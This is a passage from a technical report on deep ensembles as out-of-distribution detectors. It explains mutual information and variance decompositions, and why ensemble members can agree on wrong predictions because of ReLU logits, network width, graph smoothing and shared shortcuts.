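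Even a network with infinitely many Gaussian bumps can have low uncertainty far from the data if the bumps are in the wrong places. D'Angelo and Henning examined networks whose bumps have centres drawn at random around the origin. In the infinite-width limit, the prior variance of these networks still decreases with distance from the origin. On the two rings, uncertainty was high in the centre and in the gap between the rings, but it faded outside the outer ring. Spreading the centres more widely makes the uncertainty fade further out.

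## How a deep ensemble measures disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained on the same task and data but with different random seeds. The more their predictions differ on an input, the stronger the warning that the input is out of distribution. Unlike the variance formula of a Gaussian process, this measure does not compare the input with the training inputs.

### The training recipe

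Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an easy way to get uncertainty estimates from neural networks. The recipe is short:

1. Choose one network architecture and a number of members $M$. The default is five.
2. Give each member its own random initial weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
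4. For a new input, run every member and average the predictions.

A *proper scoring rule* is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of the cases with a given input have label A, a member does best by predicting 0.7 for A, not 1. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is already a proper scoring rule, so most classifiers need no change. An ordinary regression network does, because it outputs a single number. In the recipe each member outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and the loss for an observed value $y$ is, up to a constant,

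$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}.$$

The second term grows when the variance is too small, and the first grows when it is too large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also describe optional adversarial training, which adds training inputs altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

Many older ensembles get their variety from the data instead. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so the sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling gave enough variety without it. They attribute this to the many local minima in a network's loss, because of which different random starts can end in different solutions.

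### Variance for regression

The averaged prediction of a regression ensemble is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians. With $\bar\mu(x)$ for the average of the members' means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose five members estimate the distance to an obstacle as 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres, each with variance 1. The total variance is 3, of which 2 comes from disagreement. If all five had predicted 11 metres with variance 3, the total would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the same split for Bayesian neural networks, along with the entropy split described next.

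### Mutual information for classification

Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from member $m$, $\bar p$ their average, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ the entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The equation holds by definition, since the mutual information $I$ is the total minus the average. To see that $I$ measures disagreement, write out both entropies and replace $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm with the average of the $p_{m,k}$:

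$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of member $m$'s prediction from the average. It is never negative and is zero only if the prediction equals the average, so the mutual information is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of these divergences, which is $M$ times the mutual information, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

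*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the average member entropy counts as aleatoric. Fixing one hypothesis removes the uncertainty about which one is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from the outcome itself. Since we don't know which hypothesis is right, we average this entropy over the candidates.

Two members and two classes are enough to show the difference:

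| Members' predictions | Total entropy (nats) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both members predict 50/50, their predictions agree and indicate that the input is ambiguous. When they predict 99/1 and 1/99, both predictions are nearly certain, but at least one is badly wrong. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so its entropy is the same, but the mutual information is zero in the first case and high in the second. When both members predict 99/1, both measures are low, even if the shared prediction is wrong.

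Unlike variance, mutual information gives more weight to disagreement when the predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two members that give a class probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005. If they give 0.01 and 0.11, the variance is the same but the mutual information is 0.026, about five times as large. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) show that for two classes and a Bayesian model with plenty of data, mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability $p$ divided by $2p(1-p)$. They consider this sensible because more data could remove doubt about an outcome that is in fact nearly certain.

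The number of members, $M$, also limits the score, because mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$. For five members this limit is 1.61 nats, while the entropy of a 1,000-class prediction can reach 6.9 nats.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that in regression, the variance of the members' means can miss disagreement altogether. At Henning's fork in the road, one member might predict an even split between left and right while another predicts that everyone drives straight on. Both have a mean steering angle of zero, so the variance is zero. If the two predictions do not overlap, the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two members. Members that output a single Gaussian cannot express the even split, so mutual information has this advantage only when the members have a more flexible output.

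Mutual information has critics too. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify incoherent properties in both entropy-based measures and question whether total uncertainty is a sum of two parts. A detector can work despite some of these problems because it only needs a score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

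### Why disagreement should rise away from the data

None of these formulas mentions the training inputs, so the case for using disagreement as an OOD score rests on an argument about training. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state most of it, and it has three premises:

1. Near the training data, the loss pushes all members towards the same predictions.
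2. Far from the data, nothing in the loss does so.
3. Random differences in training lead the members to different predictions there.

If all three hold, disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a robot's energy use as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the robot's speed and $x_2$ is the difference between its payload and the usual one. The members start from random weights and train on examples that all have the usual payload, so $x_2 = 0$. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3, the value that fits the data, but never changes $w_2$, which has no effect on the loss when $x_2 = 0$. After training, the members agree at the usual payload. If the starting values of $w_2$ have variance $s^2$, the predictions at other payloads have variance $s^2x_2^2$, so disagreement grows with distance from the data.

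The members also agree at speeds that no one has recorded, because a linear model with a known slope can make only one prediction there. The second premise fails in that direction because the form of the model determines the predictions at such speeds, even though the loss does not measure them. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also carry over what they have learned to inputs that look similar. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1.

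The first premise is the most likely of the three to hold, if training succeeds and examples are plentiful. When examples are scarce or hard to fit, ensemble members can disagree on familiar inputs and cause false alarms.

The third premise is empirical and can fail. In the robot example, the factor $s^2$ comes entirely from the random start, and members that all began with $w_2 = 0$ would never disagree. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) traces the variance of very wide networks to two sources of randomness in the initial weights, each with its own pattern over the inputs. Removing part of this randomness improved OOD detection, so more variety is not always better. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for engineering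 simulations, concludes that users must check by experiment whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### Members as samples from a posterior

Bayesian inference offers a possible justification for the third premise. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and conditions on the data to get a posterior distribution. The ideal prediction averages the network's predictions over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. No one can compute that average exactly for a large network, and a deep ensemble replaces it with an average over $M$ trained networks.

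Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian, but *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that the members are like samples from an approximate posterior, because they represent different solutions that fit the data and become alike as the data rule out alternatives. If the prior in the robot example is the distribution of starting weights, the posterior fixes $w_1$ at 3 and leaves the distribution of $w_2$ unchanged, and each trained member is an exact draw from that posterior.

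The correspondence fails for real networks, even in the idealised case of infinite width and squared-error loss, as *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) shows. Before training, an infinitely wide network is a random function drawn from a GP with one kernel. Training then changes the function according to another kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which includes extra contributions from the weights before the last layer. Because the two kernels are not multiples of each other, the trained networks are not posterior samples.

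*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to climate forecasts, notes that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true posterior, because every member sits at a local optimum. Defenders reply that averaging the members' predictions can work well even if the members are not faithful samples from the posterior, and *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects ensembles to a form of Bayesian inference in which the data also determine the prior. This dispute matters less for OOD detection than it may seem, because even a detector based on an exact posterior depends on the prior. For example, far from the data, a GP's variance returns to its full prior value with the Gaussian kernel but not with a periodic one.

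Jain and Bates ask which sources of variation an ensemble captures, without using priors. On four classification tasks, three with images and one with news articles, they trained ensembles on the full data and on many randomly reweighted copies. This let them separate disagreement due to random seeds from disagreement due to the particular sample of training data. The data part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble captured the seed part well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, but by construction it omits the data part. They measured disagreement on the tasks' own test inputs, so the proportions may differ on OOD inputs.

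### Dropout, prior functions and cross-validation folds

Three other methods also produce several predictions per input, and it is not obvious whether they count as deep ensembles.

*Monte Carlo dropout* trains a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this when making predictions, running the network perhaps 20 times on each input. One can compute variance or mutual information from the runs as before. But the runs all share one set of trained weights, so they are variations on one solution. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) concludes that dropout therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. In this report, "deep ensemble" does not include Monte Carlo dropout.

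Osband and colleagues also object that duplicating every training example a thousand times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, although a thousand independent observations should reduce uncertainty. Much the same objection applies to a plain deep ensemble, because duplication does not change the average loss that its members minimise.

Their own method adds *random prior functions*. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable part compensates for the fixed part at the training inputs. Training doesn't force it to compensate exactly elsewhere, so the fixed part can keep the members' predictions different there. In the robot example, a prior function $c_mx_2$ with a random $c_m$ would restore disagreement about the payload even if every $w_2$ started at zero. For linear models with Gaussian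 noise, the method yields exact posterior samples if one also adds fresh noise to each member's training outputs and penalises large weights.

Osband and colleagues designed prior functions for agents that learn from rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, a plain ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the agent has never met. In one test, an agent had to choose the penalized move at each of $N$ steps to reach a single reward. With 20 members, only the ensemble with prior functions succeeded when $N$ was large. The test measured exploration, not OOD detection, but both need disagreement in unseen situations. Bobby He and colleagues use a related random function to supply the variance missing from infinitely wide networks, which makes the members true posterior samples in that limit. Both methods still train the members separately, so they are deep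 ensembles with an extra source of variety.

*Cross-validation folds* cause more confusion in practice. In five-fold cross-validation, developers split the data into five parts and train five networks, each on a different four parts, to estimate accuracy on unseen data. nnU-Net, a standard tool for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, does this by default, so its users have five networks without extra training. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies that estimated uncertainty in such tasks. Ten used cross-validation folds, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble.

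The difference affects the first premise because each training example is missing from one network's data. If a rare condition appears in a single scan, the network trained without that scan may disagree with the other four about an input that the full data set covers. Kirscher and colleagues think this contaminates the uncertainty estimate. Jain and Bates count sensitivity to the choice of data as part of epistemic uncertainty, though folds measure it for networks trained on only 80% of the examples.

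Kirscher and colleagues compared the two constructions on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and retinal photographs, with five networks each and otherwise identical settings. Accuracy was almost the same. The deep ensembles had lower calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, at 16.7 against 19.3 percentage points on MRI, 18.3 against 19.6 on CT, and 17.9 against 19.9 on retinal images. Each deep ensemble member was trained on a quarter more data, which may explain part of the gain. The deep ensembles were also slightly better at identifying failed cases on all three datasets, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On CT and retinal images, the fold ensembles' uncertainty matched disagreement among human experts slightly better. Neither construction was consistently better under distribution shift, so the mislabelling affects the interpretation of the score more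 than its measured performance on OOD inputs.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies the computation for training, the storage and the computation for each prediction by $M$. Tangsali and colleagues list the requirements for their three methods, one of which puts a GP on top of a neural network:

| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
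| Network with a GP output layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The members can run in parallel, which saves time if the hardware is available but does not reduce the total computation. Adding members also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

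Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread, however. Under idealised assumptions, a standard deviation computed from five samples has a relative error of about 35%, and halving that error would take 17 members. Two equally unfamiliar inputs can therefore get quite different scores by chance, which matters when the decision to brake depends on a single score.

Some variants use fewer computing resources by sharing most of the weights between members or by saving several versions of one network during a single training run. Gillis and Trappenberg report that both methods make the members less varied. BatchEnsemble's members differ only by small multiplicative adjustments to shared weights. They are nearly identical and detect OOD inputs poorly.

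## Why ensemble members can agree and be wrong

BatchEnsemble's members agree because they share most of their weights. The members of a deep ensemble share no weights, but they can still make nearly identical wrong predictions on an unfamiliar input. Tangsali and colleagues warn that when members agree this closely, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are narrow even if the shared prediction is inaccurate.

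Disagreement measures only the part of the error that ensemble members do not share, so it can fall while the error of their averaged prediction grows. Suppose five members predict a number, and each member's error on OOD inputs has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$ with every other member's error. The expected variance among their predictions is then $0.8(1-r)$, and the expected squared error of their average is $r+(1-r)/5$. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 but increases the squared error from 0.2 to 0.92.

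### Linear logits far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this fact in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to show that softmax confidence usually tends to 1 as an input moves away from the training data.

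Take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray through it, to the inputs $\alpha x$ with growing $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in a single region for good. With two classes, the logits there are $\alpha s_1 + a_1$ and $\alpha s_2 + a_2$, and the probability of class 1 is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\alpha(s_1-s_2)+(a_1-a_2)]}}.$$

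This probability tends to 1 if $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$ and to 0 if it is smaller. It does neither only when the slopes are equal. With more classes, the probability of the class whose logit has the largest slope tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, assuming that no two logits have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a temperature does not change the limit, since the same logit still has the largest slope.

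In an ensemble, each member ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one class. The mutual information then tends to the entropy of the members' split across classes, which is zero if they all predict the same class. For five members and two classes, the only possible limits are 0, 0.50 (a four-to-one split) and 0.67 (a three-to-two split).

Whether they split depends on how firmly training has fixed the slopes. Suppose the robot's networks from the previous section now classify whether the motor will overheat, and the difference between their two logits is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training again fixes $w_1$ at 3 for the speed $x_1$. It leaves the weight for the unusual payload $x_2$ at its random starting value, which for five members is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Now let speed and payload difference both equal $\alpha$:

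| $\alpha$ | Variance of the logit differences | Members' probabilities of overheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 to 0.9997 |
| 5 | 12.5 | all above 0.9999 |

The logits disagree more and more, as the predictions of a regression ensemble would, while the probabilities converge. A member would settle on the other class only if its $w_2$ were below −3. Measuring disagreement on the logits would fix this example, but not every case. In a two-dimensional classification test by D'Angelo and Henning, ReLU networks had low disagreement in areas without data, both in their logits and in their probabilities.

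Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the result to uncertainty scores. They let one feature grow without limit while the others stay fixed. Their theorem assumes that every member is a ReLU network, and that in the region where each member ends up, every logit has a non-zero slope in every feature. Four scores then settle at fixed values:

- the maximum softmax probability
- the variance of the members' class probabilities
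- the entropy of the averaged prediction
- the mutual information

If the slopes for the growing feature also differ between all classes, a single network's probability for one class tends to 1. The first conclusion doesn't require non-zero slopes, because a softmax of linear logits has a limit along any straight line. Ulmer and Cinà report that about 6.3% of the plotted points in one of their networks violated the non-zero slope condition.

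The theorem allows the fixed value to be high, as it is when members settle on different classes. But because the score stops rising, a sensor reading a thousand times outside its usual range can get the same score as one ten times outside. If the members agree, both can score as low as a familiar reading. Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, on which a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and a plain ensemble all had open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were much less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ.

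Both theorems require inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness is bounded, so neither theorem applies directly to images, and the results matter more for laboratory values or sensor readings. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the results hold for categorical features and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them, including on the most confidently classified image within a small distance of each. This lowered confidence on noise and also on images from unrelated datasets. An ensemble trained this way may need to be scored by total entropy instead of mutual information. If every member learns to give all classes equal probability on strange inputs, the members agree there, so the mutual information is zero and only the total entropy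 is high. Other fixes treat the last layer's weights as uncertain, and these belong with the networks designed to account for an input's distance from the training data.

### A kernel that measures angles

Members can also share assumptions built into their architecture before training. For example, an infinitely wide network's architecture determines its GP kernel. D'Angelo and Henning study exact Bayesian inference with such kernels, so that approximation errors cannot explain any poor detection they find.

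For one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms, and in suitable units, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,\kappa(\theta), \qquad \kappa(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. The prior variance $k(x,x)=\lVert x\rVert^2$ is not constant, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, but grows with the length of the input. After one noise-free observation at an input of length 1, the predictive variance is

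$$V(x)=\lVert x\rVert^2\bigl(1-\kappa(\theta)^2\bigr).$$

| New input | Distance from the observation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, at an angle of 30° | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Length 0.2, at an angle of 90° | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Length 10, in the same direction | 9 | 0 |

The second input is twice as far away as the first but has about a sixth of its variance. The third has no variance because, without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so one observation determines the output along the whole ray from the origin. Bias terms weaken both effects, but the prior variance still grows with the input's length. An image's length roughly corresponds to its overall brightness, so a dark image has less prior variance than a bright one, whatever it shows.

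D'Angelo and Henning found that, on the two concentric rings, the Gaussian kernel gave high variance in the empty centre and in the gap, but the ReLU kernel did not. When they sampled the weights of finite ReLU networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding method, the networks behaved much like the infinite ones. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the highest uncertainty for a familiar test digit was much higher than the lowest for a clothing image. They also searched flat slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, and these barely looked like digits.

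Those two images were chosen as extreme cases. The earlier comparison with the Gaussian kernel showed that, on average, this kernel still separated clothing from digits almost perfectly. The overlap is therefore small, although no link between the kernel and distance guarantees that. The evidence is also indirect for deep ensembles, because gradient descent does not produce exact posterior samples. Still, it shows that even exact posterior sampling would not have made these ReLU networks uncertain between the rings.

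### Larger networks, smaller disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger ensemble members disagreed less, even though a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varied the layer width and the number of training images, and measured disagreement by mutual information.

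On handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less for any given training set. On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained on few images had low mutual information, although they should have been the most uncertain of all. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not reveal this, since the wider networks were relatively more accurate for a fixed training set. In a separate test with ten convolutional networks, uncertainty on familiar images rose with the amount of training data up to about a thousand images, then began to fall. With small training sets, the ensemble was about as uncertain on images it classified correctly as on those it got wrong.

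The effect on detection depended on the dataset. With clothing as the OOD set for digits, OOD images had higher average uncertainty at every network size, although the gap shrank as the networks grew. With house numbers as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, AUROC sometimes fell below 0.5, meaning the detector usually assigned house numbers lower uncertainty than CIFAR-10 images. This happened with large networks trained on little data, which is the hole, and with small networks trained on plenty of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data, which is closer to how engineers usually train image classifiers.

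Kirsch (2025) hypothesizes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that width has its effect because a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and disagreement between ensembles shrinks as each ensemble grows. If single networks' predictions have variance $v$, the averages of groups of $M$ independent networks have variance $v/M$. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, because mutual information splits exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them, and the second grows by as much as the first shrinks.

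For explicit groups this is a mathematical fact, and Kirsch confirms it in a small regression problem with ten groups of 1 to 64 networks each. In a larger test, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and arranged them as 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on house numbers concentrated near zero and AUROC fell slightly. Kirsch argues that even this slight fall is enough to erase the advantage over simple baselines. However, the test doesn't separate the effect of larger groups from the effect of having fewer groups. The maximum mutual information is 0.69 for two groups, compared with 2.30 for 24, where the ten classes of CIFAR-10 set the limit.

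Kirsch also repeated the experiment on digits, with ten networks per ensemble and clothing as the OOD set:

| Width of the layers | Accuracy | Mean mutual information, digits | Mean mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

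Going from the narrow ensemble to the wide one halves disagreement on clothing but cuts disagreement on digits to a quarter, so the ranking improves slightly. The score can therefore shrink without getting worse at ranking inputs. The shrinkage matters most when the threshold is fixed. Engineers who tuned an alarm on the narrow ensemble and kept the same threshold for the wide one would probably miss more of the clothing, even though the wide ensemble has the better AUROC.

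To test whether a wide network contains an ensemble, Kirsch trained ten masks on a single network of width ×64, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten sub-networks had a mean mutual information of 0.086 on clothing and an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.114 and 0.848 for ten separately trained networks of that width. A single network thus produced most of an ensemble's disagreement. But training rewarded differences between the masks, so some disagreement was bound to appear, and Kirsch acknowledges that the result does not prove the hypothesis.

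Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, but calls the link speculative. In that theory, all ensemble members would converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. In the analysis by Bobby He and colleagues described earlier, however, infinitely wide members can still differ away from the data, because each trained network's output there depends partly on its random initial function.

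Not every ensemble collapses. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among the four members of an ordinary deep ensemble of small networks trained on digits.

### Smoothing in graph networks

The clearest evidence of collapse at ordinary sizes comes from graph neural networks, which process data made of linked nodes, such as road networks or molecules. Usually, each layer updates a node by combining its information with its neighbours', a step called message passing. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained five-member ensembles on eight datasets.

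One task was to predict traffic speeds on a road network from measurements at some of its nodes. The measure below is the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule that penalises confident errors, and lower values are better:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
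| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| GP with a kernel for graphs | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but scored far worse overall because its uncertainty was so misleading. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured nodes, whereas the GP's grew with distance from them. Vieira and colleagues point out that this task suits the GP, since speeds vary smoothly along roads and the nodes carry no other useful information.

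Elsewhere the ensembles beat single networks only slightly, raising the likelihood of the test answers by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression. Vieira and colleagues put the usual gain in computer vision at roughly 20%. In regression, most of the gain came from more accurate averaged predictions. On two of the three regression datasets, combining the averaged prediction with the variance estimate of one randomly chosen member worked almost as well as the full ensemble. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern.

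The members still disagreed little when the test data differed from the training data. Vieira and colleagues trained them on nodes in sparse neighbourhoods and tested them on nodes in dense ones. On one regression dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. These measures don't show how well the small remaining disagreement would rank OOD inputs. Even low disagreement can rank them well, as the clothing images showed.

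The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, as one would expect if the members had converged to separate solutions. Comparing weights therefore cannot show whether the members of an ensemble compute different functions.

Their explanation starts from the labelled nodes, where all members fit the labels and so agree. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members have little room to drift apart in between. To make this precise, they define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two linked nodes. Assume that the members fit the labels exactly and that their average energy is at most $\rho$. Then the variance between members, summed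 over all nodes, satisfies

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least energy that any fit to the labels requires, so the numerator is the energy left over for disagreement. The number $\lambda$ measures how well the unlabelled nodes connect to the labelled ones. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix restricted to the unlabelled nodes.)

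In a chain of nodes with the label 0 at both ends, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}=0$. With one unlabelled node in the middle, $\lambda=2$ and the variance is at most $\rho/2$. With nine, $\lambda$ is about 0.098 and the bound rises to about $10\rho$. Members can therefore disagree more in long unlabelled stretches, but only if their predictions have enough energy.

The bound applies to predictions for nodes, not for whole graphs such as molecules. It also assumes, without proof, that trained networks have low energy. Message passing tends to lower the energy, and in simple graph networks the energy shrinks with every layer if the weights are small enough. Consistent with this, the largest gain from an ensemble, about 14%, came on a dataset where linked nodes tend to differ. The bound does not explain why the Bayesian network did so much better on the road data with a similar architecture, and Vieira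 and colleagues acknowledge that training dynamics must play a part.

### Shortcuts that every member learns

Members can also agree on a wrong answer because they all learn the same *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

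Suppose a warehouse robot learns to recognise pallets from photographs in which every pallet has blue wrapping and nothing else is blue. The colour feature is 3 for blue and −3 otherwise, and the shape feature is 1 for a pallet and −1 otherwise. Each ensemble member is a linear classifier that starts with small random weights. On every training example, gradient descent changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight, because each weight's update is proportional to the value of its feature. When the logit for a blue pallet reaches 5, colour contributes about 4.5 of it and shape about 0.5.

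The robot now sees a grey pallet, with features −3 and 1. The logit is about −4, so the members assign "no pallet" a probability of about 0.98. If their starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of them assign a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. Adding more members or more photographs of blue pallets would not help. The random starting weights only determine which of a group of similar solutions each member reaches. The rule that uses shape alone fits the training data equally well, but it is far from these solutions.

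One remedy is to train the members to learn different rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, which trains several output layers, or heads, to fit the labelled data while giving different predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose which head to keep. D-BAT, from the same period, likewise trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on unlabelled data.

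In the pallet example, suppose the unlabelled photographs include grey pallets, and a second member has to fit the blue pallets but contradict the first member on the grey ones. It can do this with a weight of 0 for colour and 5 for shape. Its logit for a grey pallet is then 5, while the first member's is −4. The mutual information is 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two members. That is enough for a fallback even without the extra labels, because the robot can stop without knowing which member is right.

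*Diversify and Disambiguate* describes the unlabelled data and the few labels as a modest requirement. That is fair if the new setting already exists and someone can photograph it, but it is demanding for a detector, which is meant to catch conditions that nobody has collected data on. If the unlabelled photographs contain no grey pallets, nothing in training pushes the second member to use shape, and it may differ from the first in some way that doesn't matter. If the photographs show mostly familiar scenes, training the members to disagree on them can produce wrong answers and false alarms on ordinary inputs.

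Researchers use related training objectives to diversify ensembles that need less computation because their heads share one network. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that these heads become alike because they all receive the same features, labels and loss. For remote-sensing images, it proposes an objective that rewards heads for behaving differently on data that isn't clean and familiar. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) instead penalises correlated activity among the members, and reports diversity comparable to a deep ensemble's with about the computation of one network. Gillis and Trappenberg say it is still an open question how strongly shared training makes the heads alike. Matching a deep ensemble's diversity would not be enough for the grey pallet, because the members of a deep ensemble also rely on colour.

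### Hiding inputs from the members

Another way to prevent a shared dependence is to hide part of the input from each member. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, did this with controllers for simulated robots. Each member saw a fixed random subset of the sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could affect only the members that received its readings. If each of five members sees a given sensor with probability 50%, the chance that all five see it is about 3%. If that probability is 70%, the chance rises to about 17%.

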